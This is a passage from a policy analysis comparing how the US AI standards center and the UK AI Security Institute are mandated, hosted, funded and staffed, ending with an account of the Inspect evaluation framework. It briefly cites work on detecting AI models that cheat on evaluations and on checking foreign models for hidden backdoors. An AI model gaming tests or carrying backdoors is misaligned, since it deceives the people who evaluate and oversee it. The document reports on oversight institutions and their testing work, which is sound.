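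In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. SSTI, an innovation policy non-profit, reported that the center's priorities had also changed so that it could serve as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. The department's new list of tasks kept several older ones. The center would still write voluntary guidelines with the rest of NIST, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and test models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The list also added, or gave new emphasis to, evaluating foreign adversaries' AI systems, including for hidden backdoors, and representing American interests against foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome. It no longer included authenticating AI-generated content.

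Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, treated the renamed body as the same institution. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* includes the group's statement welcoming the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. The group was glad the institute survived, so it had some reason to play down the differences.

The second renaming, in autumn 2026, had little to do with the center. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reported that the whole federal government had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a term that some experts considered more aspirational than accurate. The renaming barely changed the opening sentence of the center's mission. Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, a web page about a partner organisation,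 has the earlier version. NIST's current version differs only in the center's name and the use of "SI systems" instead of "AI systems".

The center's daily work seems to have changed little with either renaming. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (summer 2026) cites two people familiar with the center who said it continued testing frontier models and doing research as it had since the Biden administration. Two anonymous sources are weak evidence, but the department's 2025 list also suggests continuity. The clearest addition is work on foreign systems, such as the evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that the center published in September 2025.

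The center's standing within the government changed more. According to Transformer, the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments in June 2026. The center also had only a peripheral role that summer when the government restricted two Anthropic models through export controls and delayed an OpenAI release. Its name and mission did not change to reflect this, so a reader who followed only the official descriptions would miss the 2026 shift and overestimate the one in 2025.

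### What the American bills copy

Two bills and a discussion draft from 2026 would give the center a basis in statute. Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell and two colleagues introduced the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) in February. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), dates from June. He and Representative Lori Trahan also wrote the much longer discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

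| | Center today | Senate bill | House bill, amended text | Great American draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation | Center for AI Security and Innovation | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Location | NIST | NIST | NIST, with an optional study of a move | Commerce Department, outside NIST |
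| Companies' models | Tests under voluntary agreements | Assessments using public or volunteered information | Tests under voluntary agreements, including classified ones | Tests, plus compulsory audits by licensed outsiders |
| Foreign adversaries' models | Evaluates them | No separate duty | Duty to evaluate them | Duty to evaluate "foreign competitors" |
| Power over companies | None | No new enforcement power | None | Can order extra audits and refer cases for enforcement |
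| End date | None | None | Five years after enactment | Three years after enactment |

None of the three uses the center's present name, since all of them predate the autumn renaming.

The Senate bill is the most conservative, in that many of its 17 functions match the 2023 mandate better than the 2025 one. This is unexpected because *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026) presents the bill as reflecting the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the center. These functions include red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses), shared test facilities, and the detection and watermarking of synthetic content, all themes of the executive order that Trump revoked. The bill would also require a consortium of companies, researchers and civil society groups like the one the original institute launched in early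 2024. It contains no separate duty to evaluate foreign adversaries' models, the center's most distinctive addition of 2025.

An earlier version of the bill would have codified the AI Safety Institute itself, and the Senate Commerce Committee approved a version by voice vote in 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The sponsors probably updated the name and framing and left much of the list alone. A mandate can therefore remain in a bill after the executive has dropped it from the office. But some items on the Senate list never had much to do with the center, such as a catalogue of high-priority occupations for AI training and a study of how AI might help combat fraud. Legislators evidently used the codification to advance other projects.

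Obernolte's House bill stays closer to the center as it was in 2025 and 2026. The version prepared for the committee's vote, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would have the center make voluntary agreements, test for the same national security risks, compare American and adversary systems, and support voluntary standards written with NIST's laboratories. The center would have to consult much the same departments as in the 2025 list. The amended bill names it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, but the act's table of contents mistakenly keeps the old name, Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

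The copying was selective. The 2025 task of opposing foreign regulation does not appear in the House bill, which instead would permit the center to share information and exchange staff with similar institutes in friendly countries. There are new provisions too:

- The center could run classified evaluations, whereas the department's list had mentioned only unclassified ones.
- Its director would have a place in any White House process on AI policy among departments, and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council.
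- Its director could publish evaluations, which matters after the events of June.
- The Secretary of Commerce "may" study whether the center should move to another agency of the department or become one itself.

Transformer describes the bill as calling for this study, but the wording lets the Secretary decline to do it. The clause giving the center a place in White House discussions was already in the Great American draft of 2 June, before the government imposed the export controls, so it was not a response to the center's marginal role in that decision.

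The drafters also revised the House bill between 16 and 22 June, mostly making it more cautious. The first version applied to "covered frontier systems", which the center would define by their capabilities. The amended version applies to AI systems "with national or economic security implications", which the center would have to define together with the heads of other agencies, including the Director of National Intelligence. The drafters removed a duty to publish standards and guidelines, and added a clause that would put the center's publications through NIST's internal review where practicable. The bill would therefore tie the center somewhat more closely to NIST, where it now sits, while allowing it to leave.

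The Great American draft copies the most and also adds the most. Of its 27 lettered duties, the first five resemble the department's 2025 list, and the next 18 reproduce the Senate bill's 17 functions and its mission statement, often word for word. Some of its cross-references are wrong. One clause requires consultation about evaluations but cites the paragraph on international standards, and another cites a paragraph as if it covered supply bottlenecks, when that paragraph concerns red-teaming with allies. Such errors are typical when drafters merge older texts without renumbering the references.

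The draft would also give the center a new kind of duty, licensing "independent verification organizations", private auditors who would check the largest AI developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each developer would have to hire a licensed auditor within a year and undergo an audit every six months. The center would set rules on the auditors' qualifications and conflicts of interest, receive their reports, order extra audits, withdraw licences, and refer possible violations to the Attorney General. It would also receive companies' reports of serious safety incidents. As Transformer points out, the draft would not oblige companies to carry out their auditors' recommendations. Still, the center would become something close to a regulator, and it would leave NIST, a standards agency that regulates almost nobody. This would be layering, since the draft leaves the old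 voluntary functions intact.

### How far the bills have got

The House bill has gone furthest. The Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, but only after Obernolte withdrew two amendments, one that would have raised the center's funding fivefold and one that would have lifted a cap on expert staff. Roll Call quoted the chairman, Brian Babin, as wanting to authorise the center without endangering the bill's later progress. The full House does not appear to have voted on it since.

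The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and PolicyRisk's bill-tracking page, *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, lists it only as introduced. The Great American draft had not yet been introduced when Transformer wrote about it. Its sponsors had attached a bar on many state AI laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), which in Transformer's judgement left it almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. The sponsors have since tried to pass parts of it separately. That Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses and must be reintroduced.

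Some senators have moved beyond the voluntary model. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill within days. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes an American AI Security Act, introduced on 18 September, with mandatory requirements. This may be the same bill, but the second report comes from an obscure news site. Cantwell, co-sponsor of the voluntary Senate bill and the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has put forward a separate framework on catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. If Congress builds a mandatory scheme around the center, that scheme may therefore matter more than writing the center's existing mandate into law.

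### British promises of a statutory footing

Britain has no bill to compare with the institute's functions, only promises. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto proposed binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In November 2024 Kyle said that the government would legislate within the following year to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding, and that it would turn the institute into an arm's-length body, separate from the department and better protected from ministers. Parliament passed no such law in that time.

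Ministers have since become less specific. Narayan (2026) wrote to the chair of the Commons business committee on 23 September 2026 that the government was examining how "our existing institutions and regulatory framework" needed to respond and was keeping the full range of interventions under consideration, which committed it to none of them. In October he promised to legislate wherever necessary, which was a little firmer, but he did not say what was necessary.

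According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the institute's directors briefed Andy Burnham on the growing risks of AI in a letter of 29 November, which he asked the institute to publish. Burnham told the Commons Liaison Committee, which questions prime ministers on policy, that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and called for international agreement on four "guardrails", one of which was that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks.

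The announcement gives the institute new tasks. It is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, offer its expertise to other countries, and help companies with independent evaluation. The Prime Minister asked the companies to be transparent but did not announce a requirement. In the release, the government sets out no plan to put the institute on a statutory footing, and the only bill it promises to pass concerns the cyber defences of essential services.

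A statute would have more to cover now than in 2024. Besides testing, the institute advises the Prime Minister and has a part in Britain's plans for its G20 presidency. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) reports that Leung also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, which is a further link between the institute and government. Drafters could define the institute only as a testing body, leaving these newer roles without legal protection, or include the roles and give Parliament more to debate.

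### Which parts of a mandate bind

The four questions from the theory of path dependence have different answers for different parts of these mandates. The name and mission statement are the simplest case. Ministers and secretaries changed them with almost no difficulty, so the early choices about them were not locked in.

Testing frontier models has remained the core task on both sides of the Atlantic, and the House bill and the Great American draft would make it a legal duty. Governments had alternatives in 2023, such as leaving the tests to companies and academics. But the same need could explain both the original choice and its persistence. Governments still lack independent knowledge of what the strongest models can do, as they did in 2023, and would probably give any new body the same task. Staff experience and working relations may have made it harder to start again, but the mandate's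 wording has not.

Inherited side duties look more like an imprint or inattention than lock-in. The Senate bill still includes synthetic content, although the center itself no longer lists it and a committee could easily strike the clause. If Congress passed the bill as it stands, however, the center would have to resume a task that its own department had dropped, and removing that duty would then take another act of Congress.

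The voluntary principle is the strongest candidate for lock-in. There was a serious alternative at the beginning, when Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed in September 2023 an independent body that would license the developers of advanced AI models. The House bill instead rules out any power to regulate, and the Senate bill rules out any new power of enforcement. Part of the reason is surely that industry's objections and many legislators' dislike of regulation shaped both the first arrangement and the bills. The Great American draft also shows that the principle has not closed off other choices.

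One clause could still turn this preference into a lasting constraint. Under the House bill, no federal, state or local government could use information a company gives the center to regulate the company's activity in that matter. This makes sense for a voluntary testing service, since few companies would open their models to a body that might pass the results to a regulator. The Great American draft repeats the clause almost unchanged, although its center would receive audit reports and refer violations to the Attorney General. A company facing a case after such a referral could argue that the clause protects information it gave the center, and a court might have to decide which provision prevails.

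If Congress enacts the clause, companies will hand over information in reliance on it. A later Congress could repeal it for the future, but it would face the objection that companies had cooperated on a promise, and it might lose some of that cooperation while the new rules took effect. Repeal would become harder with every agreement signed. This effect does not exist yet because the clause is still only in bills, so legislators can easily narrow it now, for instance by limiting the protection to a few years or exempting evidence of serious danger.

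## Host departments, budgets and staff

Ministers and officials rewrote the British and American mandates easily because they only had to change the words. Staff, money and working habits are harder to replace, and a provisional body gets most of these from its host department. An office with no statute usually has no legal personality, so its host must employ its staff, receive its public money and sign its contracts.

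The host department's hiring rules determine how quickly a provisional office can recruit and whom it can appoint without a competition, and the host's pay scales limit what the office can offer. The host's budget process determines how far ahead the office can plan. The host's habits are less visible than its rules but may last longer. Officials in a standards agency, for example, expect to publish their methods and consult industry, while officials in a ministry expect to brief their minister first. A quarrel or reorganisation in the host may also harm the office, even if it has nothing to do with the office's work.

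### A standards agency and a science ministry

The Commerce Department placed the US center in NIST, which Congress founded in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. NIST measures things, publishes its methods and helps industry agree on standards. That suited an office that would depend on developers to volunteer their models, but it left the office far from national security decisions. Commerce formally restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, but Transformer traced the decision to a contest for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Officials reportedly briefed Chris Fall, who then led the center, on what the model could do. His staff seem to have tested it days before Anthropic had to withdraw it, but their findings apparently had little effect.

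NIST's statute did not protect the center from personnel policy either. In February 2025, journalists warned that a plan to dismiss recently hired staff across NIST would fall heavily on the center because nearly everyone there was a recent hire.

The British host was a policy ministry with a seat in the Cabinet. Rishi Sunak created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in February 2023, and it took in the AI taskforce a few months later. The institute gained a minister who could argue for it, but the department had much else to do. DSIT (2026) published its last annual report a week before the Prime Minister abolished the department. The report placed the institute under the goal of "technology you can trust", and the only key indicator for that goal was the share of adults who had come across potentially harmful content online. Its ten principal risks included the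 sudden failure of a research university and long outages of public services, but none was specifically about advanced AI. An annual report is a crude guide to what ministers care about, but the department's indicator for this goal did not measure the institute's work.

Some governments can also change a body's host department more easily than others. A British prime minister can move an office that has no statutory functions simply by deciding to. In the United States, Congress let the president's general power to reorganise departments lapse in 1984. A Commerce Secretary could presumably move the center within the department, but moving it to another department, as some lawmakers have discussed, would probably need legislation.

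### Where the UK institute sits now

When Andy Burnham broke up DSIT in his first days as Prime Minister, the Cabinet Office fact sheet assigned the institute and the AI functions that moved with it only to the Cabinet Office as a whole. Two days later, on 24 July, the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) placed them in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. This office combines 10 Downing Street, a second prime ministerial base called No 10 North, and the core functions of the Cabinet Office.

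Of the teams and policy areas that had shared a department with the institute, online safety, telecoms and the Government Digital Service moved to the culture department, and science and innovation policy moved to the business department. Ball (2026) reported in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that the government's AI incubator, which builds tools for public services, would also go to the culture department, while the business department would oversee AI adoption in the economy. He thought the reorganisation might spread AI policy so thinly that nobody could keep control of it.

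Some staff kept working on AI after changing posts. Oliver Ilott is a former director of the AI Security Institute. *Director AISI*, a job advertisement from the institute in June 2026, lists him as the DSIT director general for emerging technology and AI. By August he was leading the Prime Minister's new AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

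Reorganisations usually delay work by months. One consultant told Ball that he had given up on getting anything done before September or October. The institute seems to have avoided the worst of the delay. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament on 12 October, reported that the institute's scientists were testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The White House caused the only known interruption to the institute's access to models. At the end of November, the web page on which de Zoete and Burnikell published their letter still described the institute as part of the abolished department.

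The institute already had experience of reorganisation. DSIT's accounting statement (DSIT, 2026) lists four transfers of responsibilities into the department during 2025, and the department rearranged its internal groups again in April 2026. The institute's technical staff grew past a hundred during the same period. Moving the institute is easy partly because British civil servants work for the Crown and can change departments without changing employer. Funding normally moves with the function, and Parliament approves the transfer afterwards.

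The move also restored an early arrangement. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, reported to both the Prime Minister and the science secretary when he became chair of the taskforce in 2023. The institute has remained close to Downing Street, although the ministry that housed it no longer exists.

### Money and headcount

In October 2025 DSIT (2025) published research budgets up to 2029/30, which include a line for the institute. The main American figures come from Transformer and from *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November.

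| | UK institute | US center |
|---|---|---|
| Money for one year | £66 million in 2025/26 | $10 million appropriation in 2026, plus about $5 million from a loan |
| Later years | £60 million a year planned from 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Congress decides each year |
| Staff, mid-2026 | About 200, of whom over 100 are technical | Less than a third of the British number |

The Associated Press put the center's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget, while Transformer reported that the UK institute had almost six times the center's funding. Both can be right, depending on the budget year and whether the center's loan is counted. At 2026 exchange rates, £60 million is about $80 million, or eight times the appropriation. The previous year's £66 million is about $88 million, nearly six times the center's total including the loan.

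Published headcounts for the UK institute also vary. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article carried by The Star, put the number of employees at roughly 100 in May, probably counting only technical staff. The advertisement for a director a month later put the total at about 200.

According to a note to the DSIT table, the £60 million a year will maintain current operations. If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, the institute will have about 16 per cent less to spend in real terms in 2029/30 than in 2025/26. DSIT also warned that its figures were a guide and that it might move money between programmes, a decision that now rests with the Cabinet Office. Even so, a five-year budget line lets the institute offer jobs and plan research in a way the US center cannot.

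The center's finances are much more improvised. Its loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which Congress set up to help agencies replace old computer systems, and the center is spreading $10 million from it over two years. The House bill would authorise $20 million a year, the most that a House rule on new spending allowed the committee to approve. The Great American draft would authorise $100 million. Neither would provide the money, because Congress has to appropriate authorised funds separately. A statute could therefore secure the center's existence without increasing its funding.

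### Recruiting from companies and universities

Both bodies need people whom AI companies also want, and ordinary public employment is badly suited to hiring them. British law requires the civil service to appoint on merit after a fair and open competition. In *Civil Servants*, a ministerial answer to a parliamentary question, Gould (2025) explained that ministers can bring in experts without a competition for up to two years if the need is urgent and the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, agrees. The Commission's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* gives AI as an example of a field in which the civil service struggles to recruit.

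In 2024 the institute told the Commission that AI specialists normally expect to start work about a week after applying. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the solution, "class approvals". At senior levels the Commission normally approves each exceptional appointment separately. Under a class approval it agrees in advance to a type of role and a set of conditions, and the department can then fill the posts without seeking approval for each person. The institute had to hold several technical and behavioural interviews with each candidate and report regularly on whom it hired. The Commission was satisfied enough to increase the number of appointments allowed. The provisional body thus changed the rules it had inherited, and the Commission has since offered the same method to other organisations.

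The Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 such appointments at the institute between April and October 2025. Pay Band 2 is the level of a civil service director, who would normally run a large team. The 15 include the heads of testing and alignment, but also research and software engineers. The exception evidently lets the institute offer specialists senior pay without making them senior managers. Each approval lasts 24 months.

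Even this pay is low by industry standards. Staff below the senior leaders could earn at most £145,000 in May 2026, according to The Star, and many had turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. Some described their time at the AI Security Institute as a "tour of duty". Policy staff are on ordinary pay scales. The institute advertised for a strategy lead with a deep understanding of how Whitehall works, and offered £54,415 plus the usual civil service pension. Its highly paid specialists, many of them probably on short terms, therefore work beside career officials who earn much less and can stay much longer.

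Much less is public about how the US center hires. The top of the ordinary federal pay scale is just under $200,000. Since the end of 2023, agencies have been able to hire AI specialists directly, without the usual ranking of applicants, and a 1970 law lets universities lend staff to federal agencies for up to two years at a time. The center's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led model alignment work at OpenAI. Transformer described the center's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. But it also noted that the safety documentation OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for its Mythos and Fable models listed several weaknesses found by the UK institute and none found by the center. This suggests that the center was finding fewer weaknesses, though it may have reported some that the companies did not publish.

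### Turnover and conflicts of interest

Short terms bring in people who know how the newest models work, but they also require constant recruitment. If all of the UK institute's hundred or so technical staff served two years, it would have to hire about fifty people a year to stay the same size. The true figure is lower because only some have fixed terms, but companies can also hire away the rest. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the technical staff the institute's most critical asset and advise against spreading them across too many tasks.

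Staff who leave after two years cannot defend the institute's habits for long, but those habits can outlast them if recruiters keep choosing similar people. The Star described employees from British intelligence agencies, academia and technology companies, a wider mix than the companies alone would provide. The institute's interim director in early 2026, Adam Beaumont, had been a senior AI official at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

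New recruits can bring conflicts of interest. Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, and sold his stake after he took the job. The company's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a prospective $900 billion by May 2026, so selling cost him a very large gain. American law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, so a recruit who owns shares in a company normally has to sell them or stay out of work that affects it.

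Conflicts of interest are harder to manage when staff might later leave for a company. An official who hopes for a job at a developer might hesitate to publish something damaging about it, and selling shares does not solve that problem. Britain's rules on later employment allow the government to delay or restrict a former official's next job, but a strict ban would discourage the people the institute most wants to hire.

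A related dispute arose at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research. Its chair, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to remain chair. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), committee chair Chi Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest. She asked the government whether any conflict would be too serious for Clifford to manage by withdrawing from particular decisions. ARIA does not test models, but the question matters more for a body that does.

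The Cabinet Office announced a much milder overlap in September. Jade Leung gave up her full-time posts as the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, and became the institute's vice-chair. She was also to take a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. The arrangement keeps some of her knowledge in government, but it makes the institute somewhat more dependent on people with several employers.

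### The US center in 2026

In April the center appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as its director. The White House removed him four days later, which Transformer attributed partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Experience at an AI company is a qualification for the job, but as Burns's case shows, it can also be a political liability. Fall was in charge by June. The Associated Press reported that Burns's replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been the center's acting director since then.

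The center meanwhile became less open. In May the Commerce Department, without explanation, removed a section of its website about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support.

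Two former officials told the Associated Press (AP) anonymously that the government then asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about this. Two anonymous sources are weak evidence, but the loss of the center's leaders and public reports is better documented. Critics fear that officials might alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others expect a closer connection to the president to bring the center attention and perhaps money. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right while the assessments remain unpublished.

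The center still publishes some documents. It is consulting on draft guidance about measuring uplift, the kind of document NIST has always produced. The halt affected judgements about particular companies' products, which carry more political risk than methods do. The center seems to have kept NIST's habits where the White House had little reason to object to them.

The British institute also changed its leaders, from Ilott to Beaumont and then to de Zoete and Burnikell, without a comparable loss of standing. Its advertisement for a director asked for a three-year commitment, but only as an expectation. Money and political support probably matter more than the length of a director's term.

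### New bodies at the centre of government

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), another Associated Press report, identified Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as its head. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also listed Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The force reports to the president and his chief of staff.

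The Associated Press list includes nobody from the center, NIST or the Commerce Department. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) notes that Trump did not say what powers the force would have. The force could still become the main audience for the center's findings, or it could build its own expertise and leave the center with little to do. Kupor's membership might help with recruitment, since his office sets many federal hiring rules.

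Britain's AI Taskforce is separate from the 2023 taskforce that became the UK institute. Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, chairs it and reports directly to the Prime Minister. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads it politically. In its July announcement, the government modelled the taskforce on the Vaccines Taskforce of the Covid-19 pandemic and gave it the job of improving public services and increasing growth. By October Narayan was describing it as leading a wider programme that also covered resilience to AI's risks.

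The announcement put the institute in the same office as the Taskforce but not under its command. In practice, Ilott and Leung connect the two. This gives the institute better access to the Prime Minister than a unit of DSIT would normally have. It also brings the institute's work closer to people whose main task is to promote AI, which may become awkward if a test result threatens a popular project.

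### From NACA to NASA

In 1958 the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) took over the work of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA). The case helps show how people, laboratories and habits pass from one organisation to another, and what can happen to inherited staff in a much larger institution. It reveals little about how a provisional body gains its first statute, because Congress had created NACA by law in 1915.

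After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, U.S. officials considered giving space work to the military or to the Atomic Energy Commission. In March 1958, President Eisenhower decided to build a civilian agency around the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA). The Space Act, which he signed that July, abolished the committee and transferred its staff, property, money and records to NASA. NASA opened on 1 October with about 8,000 employees, a budget of about $100 million and three main laboratories, Langley in Virginia, Ames in California and Lewis in Ohio. NACA's director, Hugh Dryden, became deputy to T. Keith Glennan, an administrator from outside NACA.

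Engineers from Langley formed the core of the team that ran Project Mercury, the first American programme to send people into space. Recruiting and training such a group from nothing would have taken years. All three laboratories are still NASA centres, although Lewis is now named after the astronaut John Glenn.

Much else changed when NACA became NASA. A committee of part-time members had governed NACA, while a single administrator who answered to the president ran NASA. NACA had done research in its own laboratories for aircraft makers and the armed forces. NASA had to build and launch spacecraft, and it bought most of what it needed from contractors. It also absorbed groups with other traditions, including the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in 1958 and Wernher von Braun's army rocket engineers in 1960. By the mid-1960s its budget exceeded $5 billion, more than fifty times what it had inherited,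 and this growth diluted NACA's influence.

The Space Act also allowed the administrator to appoint up to 260 scientists, engineers and managers outside the ordinary rules on grades and pay. A law for an AI body could do the same. The size of the limit would matter a great deal, since the UK institute has about a hundred technical staff in all.

Congress placed a coordinating council, chaired by the president, above NASA. President Eisenhower made little use of it, and President Nixon abolished it in 1973. The Super Intelligence Force and the AI Taskforce have no basis in statute, so a later president or prime minister could close them even more easily. NASA's council is only one case, but an institute may be unwise to tie its future to a coordinating body whose importance depends on who is president or prime minister.

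### What the host leaves behind

Under the four-question test, the host department itself clearly did not bind the British institute. In 2023, Sunak could have left the taskforce in Downing Street or set up a separate agency. The institute remained easy to move, and Burnham moved it to the centre of government. A future law might fix it there.

The American host is a better candidate for lock-in. The Biden administration could have chosen the Department of Energy, which has national laboratories and supercomputers. Leaving NIST would now require new hiring arrangements, new security procedures and perhaps an act of Congress, though this is still a modest burden for an office of this size. Congress also has reasons to choose NIST again, since companies trust it and it has long experience with standards. The House bill's choice of NIST could therefore reflect either path dependence or agreement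 with the original decision.

A small budget is less likely to be a lasting constraint. Officials often plan next year's budget by starting from this year's, and both the British plan and the House bill stayed close to existing levels. But a legislature can raise a small budget quickly in a crisis, as happened in NASA's early years. The center's small budget affects its successor more directly, because a later agency cannot inherit specialists whom the center could never afford to hire.

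Staff are the most likely channel of influence in both countries. Governments could have bought testing from universities or private firms in 2023, and some still could. Since then the UK institute has built a team that a new regulator would struggle to match, so Parliament has a strong reason to keep it. But the need for expertise would exist without the institute, and that need explains part of the choice. The team is also less secure than its size suggests. The 15 approvals that the Commission listed in 2025 run out during 2027, and anyone who wants to stay will normally have to win an open competition or obtain a further exception.

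## Testing methods and published standards

Specialists who finish a two-year term at the UK institute pass their software, test questions and past results on to their replacements. A testing method becomes harder to replace as these accumulate. Trained staff and a shared format discourage switching, as they did with the typewriter keyboard, and the office can compare its past results only with results obtained in the same way.

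The UK AI Security Institute's free testing software, Inspect, has become established in about two years. The safety levels that American scientists drew up for genetic engineering in the 1970s have long been established and have outlived the committee that drafted them.

### How Inspect works

The institute (AISI) released Inspect in May 2024 under an open-source licence, which lets anyone use, copy and change the code. Ian Hogarth, then the institute's chair, hoped that other safety institutes, research organisations and universities would build on it, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute launches evaluations platform*. AISI's current manual, *Inspect*, includes a four-part "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model must find hidden text, the flag, on an isolated computer.

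1. *The task.* The tester writes a short program that names a dataset and a "solver". Each row of the dataset contains an input, here the description of a challenge, and a target, the correct flag. The solver sets out how the model may work. In this exercise the model can run commands and Python code, submit up to three answers and exchange at most 30 messages.
2. *The model.* The tester chooses a model only when starting the test, by changing one setting. The same task can therefore run on models from more than 20 providers.
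3. *The scorer.* A further piece of code marks the answer, which passes if it contains the flag. For answers in free text, a model can do the marking. In one of the standard scorers, the model under test marks its own work unless the tester names a different one.
4. *The log.* Inspect saves the messages, actions and scores in a file that other testers can open and search. The files have had their own format by default since an early version, and AISI's *Eval Logs* advises users to read them through Inspect's own functions, although they can also export the contents as plain text.

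Small choices in how a test is set up affect its result. In mid-2026 AISI reported that standard tests limit how much computing power an AI agent can use, and that raising the limit changes both the agent's measured ability and how fast the most advanced models seem to improve. A new regulator that used different limits would have to retest older models to find out whether a higher score meant a stronger model, and companies may have withdrawn some of those models by then.

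### Who uses Inspect, and what leaving would cost

In June 2026 AISI counted more than 240 contributors to Inspect's code and more than 200 ready-made tests in a companion library, Inspect Evals. The US center is among the other national institutes that use the software, according to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), published under the center's previous name. According to METR's *Vivaria*, METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, is moving from its own testing tool to Inspect and advises new projects to use Inspect too.

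Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* gives the most detailed account of the drawbacks of switching frameworks. Apollo, a British organisation that tests AI models, had run tens of thousands of samples on its own framework before it tried Inspect for three months. It expected that moving its existing tests might take weeks and would introduce new bugs, and that it would lose control over the design and wait longer for new features. But a common format would make it easier to exchange tests with partners, which had been painful, and Apollo would no longer have to build everything itself. It decided that switching was worth the effort, and expected the benefit to grow if others also adopted Inspect.

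This is almost exactly the process of increasing returns that Arthur described, but leaving would take only modest work. Apollo measured the work of joining, and an organisation that left would face a similar amount and also lose the common format. A government can spare a few weeks of programming, but the institute itself would find leaving harder because it has built much more around the software. Its Engineering Playbook, published in June, also covers isolating risky tests, connecting to companies' models, researchers' workspaces and running large models on supercomputers. Replacing Inspect would mean checking that all these parts still worked together.

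The test library depends on a less secure arrangement. Arcadia Impact, a non-profit, managed it under contract to the institute in 2025 and appealed to private donors that autumn for $50,000. The appeal, Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, says the non-profit had asked the institute to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff, up from 1.5, and had received enough for 1.2. Six employees of the UK institute and two of the US center had told Arcadia Impact that some tests crashed, others gave wrong results without warning, and an update to an outside software package had stopped some from working. The donors gave the money, and the library has since more than doubled in size. Generality Labs' *Inspect Evals* names Generality Labs, a different London non-profit, as the library's maintainer.

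Part of Inspect's development has also moved outside government. JJ Allaire, who led the work at the institute, founded Meridian Labs, a non-profit that the manual now credits as joint developer. Anthropic has since given Meridian its testing tool, Petri, so that people would see the results as independent of any AI company. Changes in Whitehall have hardly affected the software. Its code is still hosted at a web address named after the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, which the government broke up in February 2023, more than a year before Inspect's release.

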